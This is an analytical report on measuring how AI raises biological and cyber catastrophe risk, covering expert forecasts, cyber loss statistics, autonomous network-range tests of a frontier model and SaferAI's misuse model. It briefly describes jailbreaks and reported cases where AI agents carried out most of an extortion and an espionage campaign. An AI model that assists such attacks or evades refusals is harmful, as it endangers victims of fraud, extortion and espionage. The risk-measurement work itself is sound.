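AI met the condition for the 1.5% forecast far sooner than the respondents expected. Most thought it would not match the top virologists on the test until after 2030. By April 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute and SecureBio had found that OpenAI's o3 model already did. Taken literally, that forecast means the median expert should then have put the risk at 1.5%. But when the institute surveyed a different panel later that year, the median for a similar outbreak in 2028 was still 0.3%. The new panel may have been less worried. Or the first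 panel may have imagined a world where AI had also advanced much further in other ways, in which case the 1.5% reflects more than the effect of passing one test.

Experts in the first survey also estimated the effect of safeguards. The median expert put the annual risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a known virus, and at 0.4% if two safeguards were also in place. The first would require frontier models to be proprietary, so that nobody could download them, and protected against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals). The second would require synthetic DNA companies in major economies to screen their customers and orders.

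The experts therefore think these measures would remove about 90% of the risk that AI added. If the same were true in GovAI's model, the 1.05% would fall to about 0.25%. The 90% figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and it assumes that companies and governments would apply the safeguards well. It also covers both measures together, so a rule's benefit would be smaller if it only required DNA screening, or if some companies already had good protection against jailbreaks.

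### Why a fivefold uplift might only double the risk

The later panel gave forecasts both before and after learning the results of the laboratory trial. Parry and colleagues surveyed 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The superforecasters came closest to the trial's results:

| Share finishing the core tasks | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
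| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between the other two groups'. Of the 15 most accurate forecasters, ten were superforecasters, five were biosecurity experts and none were virologists. This is weak evidence that forecasting skill matters more than knowledge of virology, because the groups were small, the result comes from a single trial, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant.

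The forecasters who predicted the trial most accurately rated the risk only modestly lower than the panel as a whole. Before the results came out, the median estimate of the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage was 0.3% for the whole panel and 0.18% for the 15 most accurate forecasters. Three months later, 65 of the 77 forecasters answered again, knowing the results. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%, and from 0.18% to 0.10% among the 15 most accurate.

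Parry and colleagues also asked the panel how its forecast would change if a future trial found a much larger effect. If 25% of people with AI finished the core tasks, compared with 5% of those without it, the median forecast of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%. A fivefold uplift in the trial would therefore slightly more than double the forecast risk. If risk rose in proportion to uplift, the forecast would have been 1.5%.

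Parry and colleagues report no reasons from the forecasters for this gap. Obstacles attackers face after the laboratory work can't explain the gap on their own, because obstacles that AI doesn't affect leave the ratio unchanged.

A better explanation is that novices cause only part of the risk. The survey's definition includes accidents, and some attackers already have the skills. Let *w* be the share of present risk that comes from novices, and *k* the factor by which AI multiplies their chance of success. If nothing else changes, the total risk is multiplied by:

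1 + *w*(*k* − 1)

With *k* = 5, the panel's forecasts imply that *w* is about a third. The panel also considered a trial in which half of the people with AI succeeded, and gave a median risk of 1.3%. If *k* is 10 in that case, *w* is 37%, so the forecasts are fairly consistent with each other. In GovAI's model, science graduates and everyone else without a biology doctorate account for about 26% of the present risk. Multiplying their success by five would double the total risk, which is close to the panel's answer. A fivefold uplift is therefore compatible with a twofold rise in risk, though the forecasters may not have reasoned this way.

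Differences among novices could also weaken the effect. The few who would succeed without AI are probably unusually capable, and may be better at evading the police than those whom AI newly enables. GovAI's text suggests operational success of about 20% for novices generally and 50% for those able to make a virus unaided. With those figures, a fivefold rise in laboratory success would multiply the number of novices who could carry out an attack by only 2.6. GovAI leaves operational success unchanged in its AI scenario because it assumes AI's help with planning roughly cancels this effect.

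Greater intent could raise the estimate. If the fivefold uplift also doubled the number of novices who tried, GovAI's central values would give a 3.3-fold rise in total risk. An analyst shouldn't multiply the whole pre-AI rate of epidemics by a trial's risk ratio, because the ratio applies only to the group the trial represents. Any change in intent or operational success needs its own evidence.

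If the panel's forecasts are right, the effect will be small for some years. After learning the trial's results, the median forecaster expected 7% of people with AI to succeed if researchers repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. If the internet-only rate stayed at 6.6%, the 2030 forecast would imply a risk ratio of about 1.7. If novices accounted for a third of outbreak risk, that ratio would raise the total by about 22%. But forecasters have been wrong in both directions, with the first panel underestimating AI on a written virology test and the second overestimating it in the laboratory.

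## How often cyberattacks cause very large losses

No terrorist has ever caused an epidemic, so estimates of biological risk rely heavily on judgement. Cyber analysts have far more incidents to count. In 2025 people filed 1,008,597 complaints with the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) and claimed losses of $20.9 billion, according to the *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Very large losses are much rarer, and the number of catastrophes depends on how large a loss must be to qualify.

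*Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counts a cyberattack as catastrophic only if it causes casualties and destruction, and concludes that none ever has been. *Rewriting History* (Johansmeyer, 2026) counts events that caused at least $800 million in losses at 2025 prices, spread over many victims, and lists 24 since 1998. Ten of them cost more than $10 billion, and none cost more than $100 billion. A faulty software update caused one of the events, the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, so a misuse baseline should exclude it.

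### Complaints, databases and insurance claims

Fraud accounts for about 85% of the losses in the FBI's complaint data. Data breaches, ransomware, malware, botnets and hijacked phone numbers together account for about $518 million, or 2.5% of losses. Ransomware, which locks a victim's files until someone pays, accounts for 3,611 complaints and $32 million in losses, or roughly $9,000 per complaint.

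The ransomware figure is far too low, as the FBI acknowledges. It normally omits lost business, wages, equipment and the cost of outside help. Some victims give no figure, and others report to an FBI field office instead of IC3. In 2024 a single ransomware attack on Change Healthcare, which processes payments for American hospitals, cost its owner UnitedHealth $3.09 billion, according to *The financial toll of the Change Healthcare hack* in Becker's Hospital Review. That is nearly 100 times the ransomware losses IC3 recorded for all of 2025.

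Incident databases have the opposite bias, because large attacks attract more attention than small ones. Johansmeyer collected 93 public estimates from 20 sources, many of them popular lists of the worst computer viruses. For ten of his events he had only one estimate, or several identical ones that were probably copied from one another. He also left out attacks on a single company, such as the $1.4 billion Equifax breach, which he discusses in The Loop's *Surprising stats the worst economic losses from cyber catastrophes*. That makes sense for insurers, who worry about thousands of claims arriving at once, but a misuse baseline counts a $1.4 billion loss the same whether it falls on one company or thousands.

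Insurance claims are more reliable, since an insurer usually checks a loss before paying. But they cover only policyholders, and payments stop at the policy limit, so claims don't show the full size of the largest losses. Policies may also exclude a supplier's losses when a major customer stops buying, according to a study of the Jaguar Land Rover attack reported in *Jaguar cyberattack the UK's most expensive to date* (Hallam, 2025). The cyber insurance market is also still small. Lloyd's, the London insurance market, put global cyber premiums for 2022 at just over $9 billion (Lloyd's, 2023), less than one common estimate of the damage from the 2017 NotPetya attack.

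An analyst could use the complaints for frequent fraud, the claims to check individual losses, and the databases for the largest attacks. Adding all three would count many losses more than once.

### The largest attacks

These are six of the largest or best-known attacks, at the prices of the time:

| Attack | Estimated loss | Whose loss | Where the estimate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoBig, 2003 | $37 billion | Wider economy | Security firm mi2g and others, in Johansmeyer |
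| MyDoom, 2004 | $38 billion | Wider economy | Repeated press and company figures, in Johansmeyer |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $10 billion | Wider economy | White House, in Johansmeyer |
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4 billion | Wider economy | Modelling firm Cyence, in Johansmeyer |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $3.1 billion | UnitedHealth only | UnitedHealth's accounts, in Becker's Hospital Review |
| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | $2.5 billion (£1.9 billion) | British economy | Cyber Monitoring Centre, in Hallam |

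The Jaguar Land Rover attack stopped production for about five weeks and affected more than 5,000 organisations. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, a non-profit funded by the insurance industry, estimates the cost at £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*. The Independent's *Cost of Jaguar Land Rover cyber attack revealed* reports that Jaguar Land Rover bore just over half of the cost, so counting only the company's own loss would nearly halve the estimate.

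The Change Healthcare figure excludes hospitals' losses. Nearly 1,000 hospitals answered a survey for the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024), and 94% reported a financial impact. Nearly 60% of those whose cash flow suffered put the effect on revenue at $1 million a day or more. Adding these amounts to UnitedHealth's loss would overstate the total, because some of the revenue was only delayed. UnitedHealth lent $9.03 billion to healthcare providers in 2024, and they had repaid about half of it when the company reported its annual results. Johansmeyer's dataset uses an early projection of $1.6 billion for this attack, about half of what UnitedHealth later reported for its own losses.

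Estimates for the older attacks are much less reliable. For NotPetya, malware that spread to at least 65 countries, two RAND researchers gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion. Johansmeyer excludes both ends as outliers, which leaves a range of $8 billion to $10 billion, but the $8 billion figure comes from his own off-the-cuff remark at an insurance workshop.

Johansmeyer also relies on mi2g's figures when choosing estimates for the email worms SoBig, MyDoom, Klez and Swen. At 2025 prices, they make up about 57% of his $356 billion total. Critics accused mi2g of exaggerating cyber risks, and Johansmeyer acknowledges the problem. In the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective*, he notes that the American government called NotPetya the most costly cyberattack in history. His own data rank it tenth. If the government was right, his figures for the earlier worms are too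 high.

### Fitting the tail

Analysts estimate how often an attack might cost more than any on record by extrapolating from known large attacks. Cyber losses have a heavy tail, meaning that a few very large events account for much of the total, so the estimate depends greatly on the shape of the curve used to extrapolate.

The analyst first chooses a loss threshold, such as $1 billion. It has to be high enough for the losses above it to follow a regular pattern, and low enough to leave a usable number of events. Statisticians call this approach "peaks over threshold", and *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) uses it.

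Johansmeyer's list has 21 attacks that each caused at least $1 billion in losses in the 28 years from 1998 to 2025, or 0.75 a year. But 13 of them happened by 2004, and the eight from 2005 to 2025 average about 0.38 a year.

Finally, the analyst estimates how quickly larger losses become rarer. In the simplest model, a Pareto distribution, the number of attacks per year that cost more than *x* is:

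rate above *x* = λ × (*x* ÷ *u*)^(−α)

Here *u* is the threshold, λ is the yearly rate above it, and α is the tail exponent. A lower α means a heavier tail. One standard way to estimate it from *n* losses above the threshold is the Hill estimator:

α = *n* ÷ Σ ln(*x*ᵢ ÷ *u*)

Each *x*ᵢ is one of the losses. If many of them are far above the threshold, the sum is large and α is small.

As an illustration, suppose that 0.5 attacks a year cost more than $1 billion:

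| Loss | Attacks per year if α = 1 | Attacks per year if α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Above $1 billion | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Above $10 billion | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Above $100 billion | 0.005 | 0.02 |
| Above $1 trillion | 0.0005 | 0.004 |

The two exponents give the same estimate at $1 billion, but the ratio between their estimates doubles with every tenfold increase in the loss, reaching eight at $1 trillion.

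Published estimates of the tail exponent for cyber losses are mostly below 1. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) gives a range of 0.6 to 0.7, compared with 0.7 to 1.2 for banks' operational losses. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* (2024) gives the same range for cyber losses. Both papers cite the same two earlier studies, so their agreement adds no evidence. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* also finds exponents below 1, using losses from 2008 to 2020 across business sectors and types of risk.

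An exponent that fits losses of a few million dollars may not hold for losses of many billions. Applying the Hill estimator to Johansmeyer's 21 attacks gives an exponent of about 0.5, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.3 to 0.7, which would be an even heavier tail than in the published studies. But using only the five attacks since 2009 gives about 1.1, with an interval from 0.35 to 2.2. Much of the difference comes from the large, doubtful loss estimates for the early email worms. Dropping those estimates would give a lighter tail but leave almost no data.

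### Why the average needs a ceiling

If losses follow a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1 or less, the expected annual loss is infinite. With an exponent of 1, attacks that cause losses of $10–100 billion are ten times rarer than those that cause losses of $1–10 billion, but ten times as costly on average. The same is true of each tenfold band above that, so every band adds the same amount to the expected annual loss. At 0.5 attacks a year above $1 billion, that amount is about $1.15 billion a year. The distribution has no upper limit, so there are infinitely many bands and their sum is infinite.

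With an exponent of 0.7, each band adds about twice as much to the total as the one below it. With an exponent of 1.5, each adds about a third as much, so the total is finite, but the average is still hard to estimate. *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (2022) explains that exponents between 1 and 2 give a finite mean but an infinite variance, so one new disaster can shift the average a lot.

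Real losses can't be infinite, because there is only so much to lose. *Risk exchange under infinite-mean Pareto models* mentions two remedies: cutting the distribution off at some level, or making its far end fall away faster. The table below continues the same example, treating any loss above the ceiling as equal to it:

| Ceiling on one attack | Expected annual loss if α = 1 | Expected annual loss if α = 0.7 |
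|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | $2.8 billion | $5.5 billion |
| $1 trillion | $4.0 billion | $12 billion |
| $10 trillion | $5.1 billion | $25 billion |

The expected loss varies ninefold across the table, although every cell assumes the same number of attacks above $1 billion. The attack record can help narrow down the exponent, but it contains no evidence about the ceiling. An agency that published only one of these numbers would conceal its most important assumption, the ceiling.

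### Insurers' scenarios

Insurers fill the gap by modelling the cost of hypothetical disasters. In the best-known example, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies modelled an attack on a major payments system. They estimated that the attack, if it happened, would cause an average global loss of $3.5 trillion over five years, including $1.1 trillion in the United States. Lloyd's puts the expected loss, which also accounts for the chance that the attack never happens, at $140 billion, one twenty-fifth of that.

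Lloyd's scenario has three levels of severity, from a $2.2 trillion loss with a probability of 3.32% to a $16 trillion loss with a probability of 0.12%. Lloyd's describes the probabilities as covering the next five years, but labels them "1 in 30-year" and "1 in 1,000 year", which normally describe annual chances. The expected loss is $28 billion a year if the probabilities cover five years, and $140 billion a year if they are annual. An agency would have to establish which is correct before using the estimate.

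Even the lower figure is high compared with the record. The least severe version would cost 30 times as much as SoBig, the most expensive event in Johansmeyer's data. Extending the illustrative curve to $2.2 trillion gives a five-year probability of about 0.1% with an exponent of 1, or 1.1% with an exponent of 0.7. Lloyd's estimates 3.9% for this one type of attack. Its estimate may be higher partly because it includes five years of lost economic output.

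Market prices are of little use for checking such probabilities. Outsiders can learn something about hurricane risk from what insurers pay for protection against the worst years. But Lawfare reports that cyber insurers have mostly preferred to pass a share of their business to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, rather than buy separate cover for systemic events.

### Whether the danger is overstated

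Johansmeyer argues that people exaggerate the economic danger of cyberattacks. Natural disasters cost $320 billion in 2024 alone, nearly as much as all 24 cyber events in his data. Those events cost an average of $14.8 billion each, and no cyber event since 2009 has reached that level. He told War on the Rocks that recent data had made the gap between natural and cyber disasters "more lopsided".

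In The Loop's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, he describes events as becoming more frequent but less severe, while *Rewriting History* says that both frequency and severity have fallen steeply since 1998. The two accounts of frequency can both be true, because the four events in 2023 and 2024 were an increase from the quiet years before them, but not from the early 2000s.

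Eling, by contrast, warns in *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks* that disruptions could set off a chain reaction across the economy, citing WannaCry, which spread across 150 countries and disabled computers in British hospitals. Part of the dispute is over what counts as a catastrophe. Security Boulevard's *Debunking Common Myths About Catastrophic Cyber Incidents* (2024) rejects the claim that no cyber catastrophe has ever happened, arguing that people who make it usually consider only financial catastrophes.

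The rest of the dispute is about how much we can learn from 28 years of data. In the illustrative case, the chance of seeing no attack that costs more than $100 billion in that time is 87% if the exponent is 1 and 57% if it is 0.7. The absence of such an attack therefore favours the lighter tail by only about 1.5 to 1. Johansmeyer has good evidence that economies can absorb the kinds of attack that have already happened, but his data can't rule out a much larger one.

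Arguments about how a disaster would unfold can supplement a count of past events. In 2015, Lloyd's published a blackout scenario with losses of $243 billion to more than $1 trillion. In *Lights Out*, Johansmeyer (2025) compares past blackouts and finds that those caused by cyberattacks were less severe and easier to fix than people had feared. He concludes that a cyberattack is highly unlikely to cut power to tens of millions of people. His argument is a better reply to the scenario than the lack of a precedent, but it depends on attackers and power grids staying much as they are.

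### Recovering the rate before AI

Recent cyber data no longer provide a pre-AI rate, because chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022. Losses reported to IC3 doubled from $10.3 billion in 2022 to $20.9 billion in 2025. IC3's 2025 report was the first to include a section on AI, which covered 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to Security Boulevard's *Cyber Fraud Cost Americans $17 Billion in 2025, AI Scams Make List* (2026).

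Subtracting the $893 million would not give the losses that would have occurred without AI. Victims often can't tell whether a scammer used AI, so the figure misses some cases. It also includes frauds that would have succeeded without AI, and there is no equivalent figure for earlier years.

*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (2022) found that both the frequency and the severity of cyber losses varied greatly over time. More recently, IC3 received only 27% more complaints in 2025 than in 2020, but the average loss per complaint rose from about $5,300 to $20,700. Scams may have become costlier, or people with large losses may have become more likely to report them. The ransomware market also changes quickly, and the FBI received reports of 63 new variants in 2025. Johansmeyer suggests that maturing cyber defences help explain why the largest attacks became rarer after 2007.

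An analyst can freeze the rate at an earlier period or project the earlier trend forward. Freezing keeps AI out of the data, but assumes that nothing else would have changed. Projecting a trend allows for other changes, but requires a guess about how they would have continued. Applied to the IC3 losses for 2020 to 2022, which were $4.2 billion, $6.9 billion and $10.3 billion, the methods give very different answers:

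| Method | 2025 losses without AI | Left for AI to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze losses at the 2022 level | $10.3 billion | $10.6 billion |
| Extend a straight line from 2020–2022 | $19.3 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Continue the 2020–2022 growth rate | $39.6 billion | −$18.7 billion |

The last result shows that three years of rapid growth, partly during a pandemic, are a poor basis for a forecast. It doesn't mean that AI prevented $18.7 billion in losses.

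There have been too few of the largest attacks to establish whether they have become more frequent. Johansmeyer's list has five attacks that caused losses of at least $1 billion between 2005 and 2022, or 0.28 a year. Adding the Jaguar Land Rover attack to his list gives four in the three years since. If the rate had stayed the same, the chance of at least four would be about 1%. But that figure depends on two attacks with estimated losses of exactly $1 billion, those on the file-transfer program MOVEit and the car-dealer software company CDK. Without them there are two attacks, and the chance of at least two at the earlier rate is about 20%. Even if the rate did rise, the cause could be changes in ransomware groups or in reporting rather than AI.

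Freezing the baseline at its 2022 level is the safer choice for a rate that was stable before 2023, such as the number of attacks of one kind on one type of target. For a figure that was already rising or falling, the analyst should also calculate a baseline by extending the trend in a straight line, and report the gap between the two. In the IC3 example, that gap is $9 billion, about ten times the losses that the FBI labelled as related to AI.

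## Measuring AI's effect on cyberattacks and the losses that follow

Loss records can't be used to separate AI's effect on cybercrime from everything else that has changed since 2022. More direct evidence comes from tests in which an AI system attacks on its own, trials that compare people with and without AI, and reports of real attacks. Only the trials measure uplift, and there are very few of them. The most detailed published model of AI's effect on cyber losses, from SaferAI, therefore relies on experts and language models to estimate how much AI helps attackers.

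### Tests without a human attacker

In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a network range (a simulated computer network for attack exercises). The model finished the exercise in 3 of 10 runs, and a later checkpoint (saved version) of the model finished it in 6 of 10.

Ten runs of each version are too few to show that the later one was twice as good. The 95% intervals for the success rate are about 7% to 65% for the first version and 26% to 88% for the second. If the two were equally capable, a gap at least this large would appear more than a third of the time. But even three successes show that the model could complete the exercise without human guidance.

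This is a capability evaluation, and uplift also depends on what the attacker could have done without AI. Suppose an expert team finishes a range 80% of the time unaided and 85% with AI, while a novice goes from 0% to 40%. The same model adds 5 percentage points for the experts and 40 for the novice. AISI's result doesn't show either increase, how often a real company's staff would notice the intrusion, or how much the victim would lose.

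### Few trials with people

No published cyber trial appears to be equivalent to Hong and colleagues' randomised laboratory trial. Two studies from February 2026 come closer than the autonomous tests do, but neither makes the same comparison.

Two 2026 studies use capture-the-flag contests, in which people solve security puzzles and submit a hidden piece of text as proof. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* observed teams using an AI assistant at an in-person contest and compared them with autonomous agents. That comparison can show what people add to AI, but it doesn't measure uplift, which is the improvement people get from using AI. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* followed a novice who used AI and compared the results with those of people who had attempted a national challenge. Those people were not a control group because they differed from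 the novice in more than access to AI.

Many teams in the contest had planned to work alongside the assistant, but under time pressure they handed it whole tasks. If attackers do the same, a model's performance in autonomous tests may be a fair guide to what a novice can achieve with it. In biology, though, novices with AI often did worse than the models alone, so an analyst shouldn't assume the two are equal.

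Cyber trials should be easier to run than biological ones, since a hacking contest gives a clear score within hours. The most skilled attackers are hard to study this way, because nobody can recruit a leading state's hackers and randomly withhold AI from half of them.

### Real attacks that used AI

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises two cases that Anthropic reported in 2025. In the first, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, demanding ransoms of up to $500,000. In the second, the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, a Chinese state-sponsored group targeted government agencies and technology companies. Anthropic found that AI carried out 80–90% of the campaign's tactical work.

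These cases are good evidence that attackers use AI for serious work, but poor evidence of added losses, because estimating those also requires knowing what the same people would have done without AI. GTG-1002 had a state behind it and might have spied on the same targets with more staff. The extortionist might have attacked nobody, or might have bought ransomware from another criminal. Even if all 17 victims had received the highest demand and paid it, the ransoms would have totaled $8.5 million.

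Developers also see only the misuse of their own models, and they choose which cases to publish. Failed attempts rarely make a good case report. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face does not help measure misuse, because no human attacker took part.

### SaferAI's nine scenarios

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies SaferAI's six-step method to nine kinds of attack. The last column below shows whether the expected annual loss rises or falls when the attackers have the best AI of late 2025.

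| Attacker | Attack | Target | Change in expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Email and invoice fraud | Small and medium-sized firms | Up (largest rise) |
| One to three people | Data theft and extortion | Organisations with sensitive data | Up |
| One to three people | Stealing logins to sell to other criminals | Small and medium-sized firms | Up |
| Group of about ten | Overloading online services | Banks, retailers, telecoms firms | Up |
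| Group of about ten | Ransomware | Small and medium-sized firms | Up |
| Group of about ten | Ransomware | Large firms | Down |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage | Regional power company | Up |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage | Multi-state power company | Up |
| Top unit of a leading state | Espionage | Defence contractor | Down |

Seven of the nine losses rose, but the scenarios were chosen partly for the help AI was expected to give, so this doesn't mean that AI makes seven in nine kinds of cybercrime worse.

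For each scenario, Murray and colleagues first estimated the losses attackers would cause with little or no help from AI. Their data mostly came from the previous two or three years, when some criminals already had chatbots. The researchers argue that these chatbots were too weak to matter much. In May 2024, for example, GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of the tasks in Cybench, one of the two benchmarks they use.

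Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, which the researchers ranked by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. The researchers linked each factor in a scenario to one of the two benchmarks and estimated the factor's value for AI able to solve tasks up to a given difficulty. For late 2025, they assumed AI could solve about 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench. They also modelled a "saturated" level, at which AI can reliably do every task in both.

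People supplied these estimates for only one scenario, ransomware against small and medium-sized firms. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part in a Delphi study. Each gave a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and a level of confidence in that range. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then answered again. The scenario required 50 sets of estimates from each expert, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty.

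Repeating that for all nine scenarios would have taken far more expert time, so the researchers used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. One human expert checked the results for implausible values. When sampling from the ranges, the researchers used one expert's answers for every factor in a given draw, which kept that expert's optimism or pessimism consistent.

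### One scenario in numbers

The worked example in the appendix is the same ransomware scenario. The attackers are "affiliates", criminals who rent ransomware from a larger operation and share the ransom with it. Before AI, the values are:

| Factor | Most likely value | Range (5th to 95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 1 to 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 75 to 500 |
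| Chance of success | 6.4% | separate range for each step |
| Ransom per success, averaged over payers and non-payers | $165,000 | $50,000 to $400,000 |
| Recovery cost per success | $650,000 | $300,000 to $1.5 million |

The two costs add up to about $0.8 million, so the expected annual loss is:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

That is 2,000 attempts a year, of which 128 succeed.

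Murray and colleagues arrive at ten groups by starting from an estimated 700 affiliates worldwide. They assume that about 200 of these are groups of roughly ten people, and that 40% of those groups attack firms of the right size. Of the groups that remain, they assume that 40% both steal and lock data, and that 29% of those get in by the method in the scenario. That leaves just over nine groups, which they round to ten. Each step is reasonable, but small changes to several of them could easily halve or double the result.

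The number of attempts is harder to estimate because criminals don't publish their failures. Murray and colleagues estimated about 150 attempts a year from available staff time, 350 from past successes, and 400 from the income a group needs, then settled on 200. However, the two higher estimates assume that about 10% of attempts succeed, while the scenario uses 6.4%. At 6.4%, they become roughly 550 and 625, both above the published range. Using 550 attempts would raise the annual loss to about $280 million.

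A rough check against ransom payments supports the lower number. With 200 attempts each, the ten groups would collect about $20 million a year. If all of the estimated 3,000 affiliates earned at the same rate, ransoms would total about $600 million, reasonably close to the $813 million that the analytics firm Chainalysis counted for 2024. With 550 attempts, the total would be about $1.7 billion, about twice that count. The check isn't fully independent, since it uses the same guess about the number of affiliates.

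The 6.4% comes from multiplying the chances of success at nine steps, each between 50% and 90%. Recovery, rather than ransom, makes up about 80% of the cost of a successful attack. That estimate comes from a survey of companies by the security firm Sophos. The 2024 edition asked about each company's most significant attack, and if the later survey did the same, the average cost may be too high.

### What changed with AI

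For the same scenario, the simulated experts gave these most likely values:

| Factor | Without AI | Late-2025 AI | AI that saturates the benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
| Chance of success, multiplying the nine steps | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Cost per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.95 million |

The last two rows combine several published values, and calculating them by hand can be misleading. Multiplying down the columns gives a loss of $102 million without AI, about $260 million with late-2025 AI and about $600 million at saturation. But Murray and colleagues' simulation, which uses the full ranges, gives a most likely loss of $103 million with late-2025 AI and $196 million at saturation.

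Comparing the simulated $103 million with the $102 million baseline is not a sound way to measure AI's effect, and neither is comparing the two hand calculations. The first comparison implies that AI added almost nothing, and the second implies that it added about $160 million. The simulation allows each of the nine steps to go much worse than expected, and one bad step lowers the overall chance of success. The simulation's most likely value for that chance with late-2025 AI is 1.6%, far below the 11% in the table.

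SaferAI measures uplift by comparing simulated means, which is the right comparison for an expected annual loss. With late-2025 AI, the simulated losses range from $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. If they are roughly lognormal, as the earlier approximation assumed for GovAI's results, the mean is about $450 million, more than four times the most likely value. To find how much of that mean loss AI added, an agency would also need the mean of a simulated baseline, but the worked example gives the baseline only as a product of single values.

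The results for the two scenarios in which losses fell also need careful interpretation. The simulated experts reasoned that AI tools of that time could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which may be true. But Murray and colleagues also identify an artefact of the method as a cause. The baseline ranges were often lopsided, with a small chance of very high values, and the language models tended to replace them with narrower, more even ones.

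An invented case shows how this can turn a rise into a fall. For quantities such as the number of groups, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose mean is:

mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose a baseline has a lowest value of 1, a most likely value of 10 and a highest value of 60, which gives a mean of 16.8. If a language model then estimates 8, 12 and 16 for a world with AI, the most likely value rises by 20%, but the mean falls to 12 because the highest value is so much lower. The same artefact could have hidden part of the uplift in the other scenarios, including some of the seven in which losses rose.

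None of the four factors explains most of the change across all scenarios. The number of attempts per attacker is not the largest contributor in any of them.

### Where people and language models disagreed

The nine experts and the language models both estimated the ransomware scenario, so Murray and colleagues could compare their estimates. For the chances of success at each step, the models' estimates were within 6% of the experts' on average and never differed by more than 15%. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the models' estimates were up to 70% lower.

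Because these differences multiply, the experts' estimates implied a much larger rise in total risk than the language models' estimates did, at times by more than a factor of ten. The experts also gave much more weight to extreme outcomes. Their uncertainty grew as the hypothetical AI improved, while the language models' uncertainty followed no clear pattern.

The researchers suspect that the simulated results are too low, but agreement with the human experts wouldn't prove an estimate correct. The experts disagreed widely about quantities. One gave a value that was a third of the baseline, apparently without noticing it, and another gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. The language models sometimes estimated less harm for a more capable AI, despite being told that it could also do all the easier tasks.

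Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact values for decisions, but consider the results useful for comparing risks and finding where experts disagree. This seriously limits their use in regulatory analysis. In this scenario, a twofold uplift on the $102 million baseline would add $102 million a year, and a twentyfold uplift would add $1.9 billion. A rule costing $500 million a year could pass or fail depending on whether the agency relied on the human estimates or the language models' estimates.

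### The Berkeley proposal

Jackson and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, want to use similar modelling to decide when AI-enabled cyber risk has become intolerable. They object that AI companies' safety thresholds are mostly yes-or-no tests and depend on vague words such as "meaningful" and "significant". Many companies also compare a new model with existing AI instead of with a world without AI, so each model can appear to add little risk while the total keeps growing.

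The proposed tool is a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities. Each node is an uncertain quantity, such as the quality of AI-written messages. An arrow from one node to another means the first affects the probabilities of the second. An analyst sets those probabilities using data or expert judgement, and can update the whole network when new evidence arrives.

Jackson and colleagues' case study is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages. The case study covers more realistic messages, personal targeting, automated infrastructure and higher volume, as well as defenders' AI tools. A much smaller version, with invented numbers, shows how such a network works.

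Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI has become very good at writing personalised messages. This affects two other nodes:

| | If AI is very good | If it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that attackers send many more messages | 70% | 30% |
| Chance that many more recipients are fooled | 60% | 20% |

Overall, the chance of a surge in messages is 50% and the chance that many more people are fooled is 40%. Because they share a cause, the chance of both is higher than the 20% that independence would imply:

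0.5 × (0.7 × 0.6) + 0.5 × (0.3 × 0.2) = 24%

Now suppose that email companies report a surge in messages. By Bayes' theorem, the chance that AI has become very good at writing them is:

(0.7 × 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = 70%

The chance that many more people are fooled then rises from 40% to 48%, although nobody has yet measured how many are fooled. If a later survey finds that recipients are no easier to fool, the chance that AI has become very good drops back to 54%.

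This kind of updating would suit cyber risk, where new incident reports, benchmarks and surveys arrive all the time. Jackson and colleagues suggest a way to use it to test a model, which is to check whether a network given only the earlier evidence would have predicted campaigns such as GTG-1002's. That would be a harder test than asking experts whether the diagram looks right.

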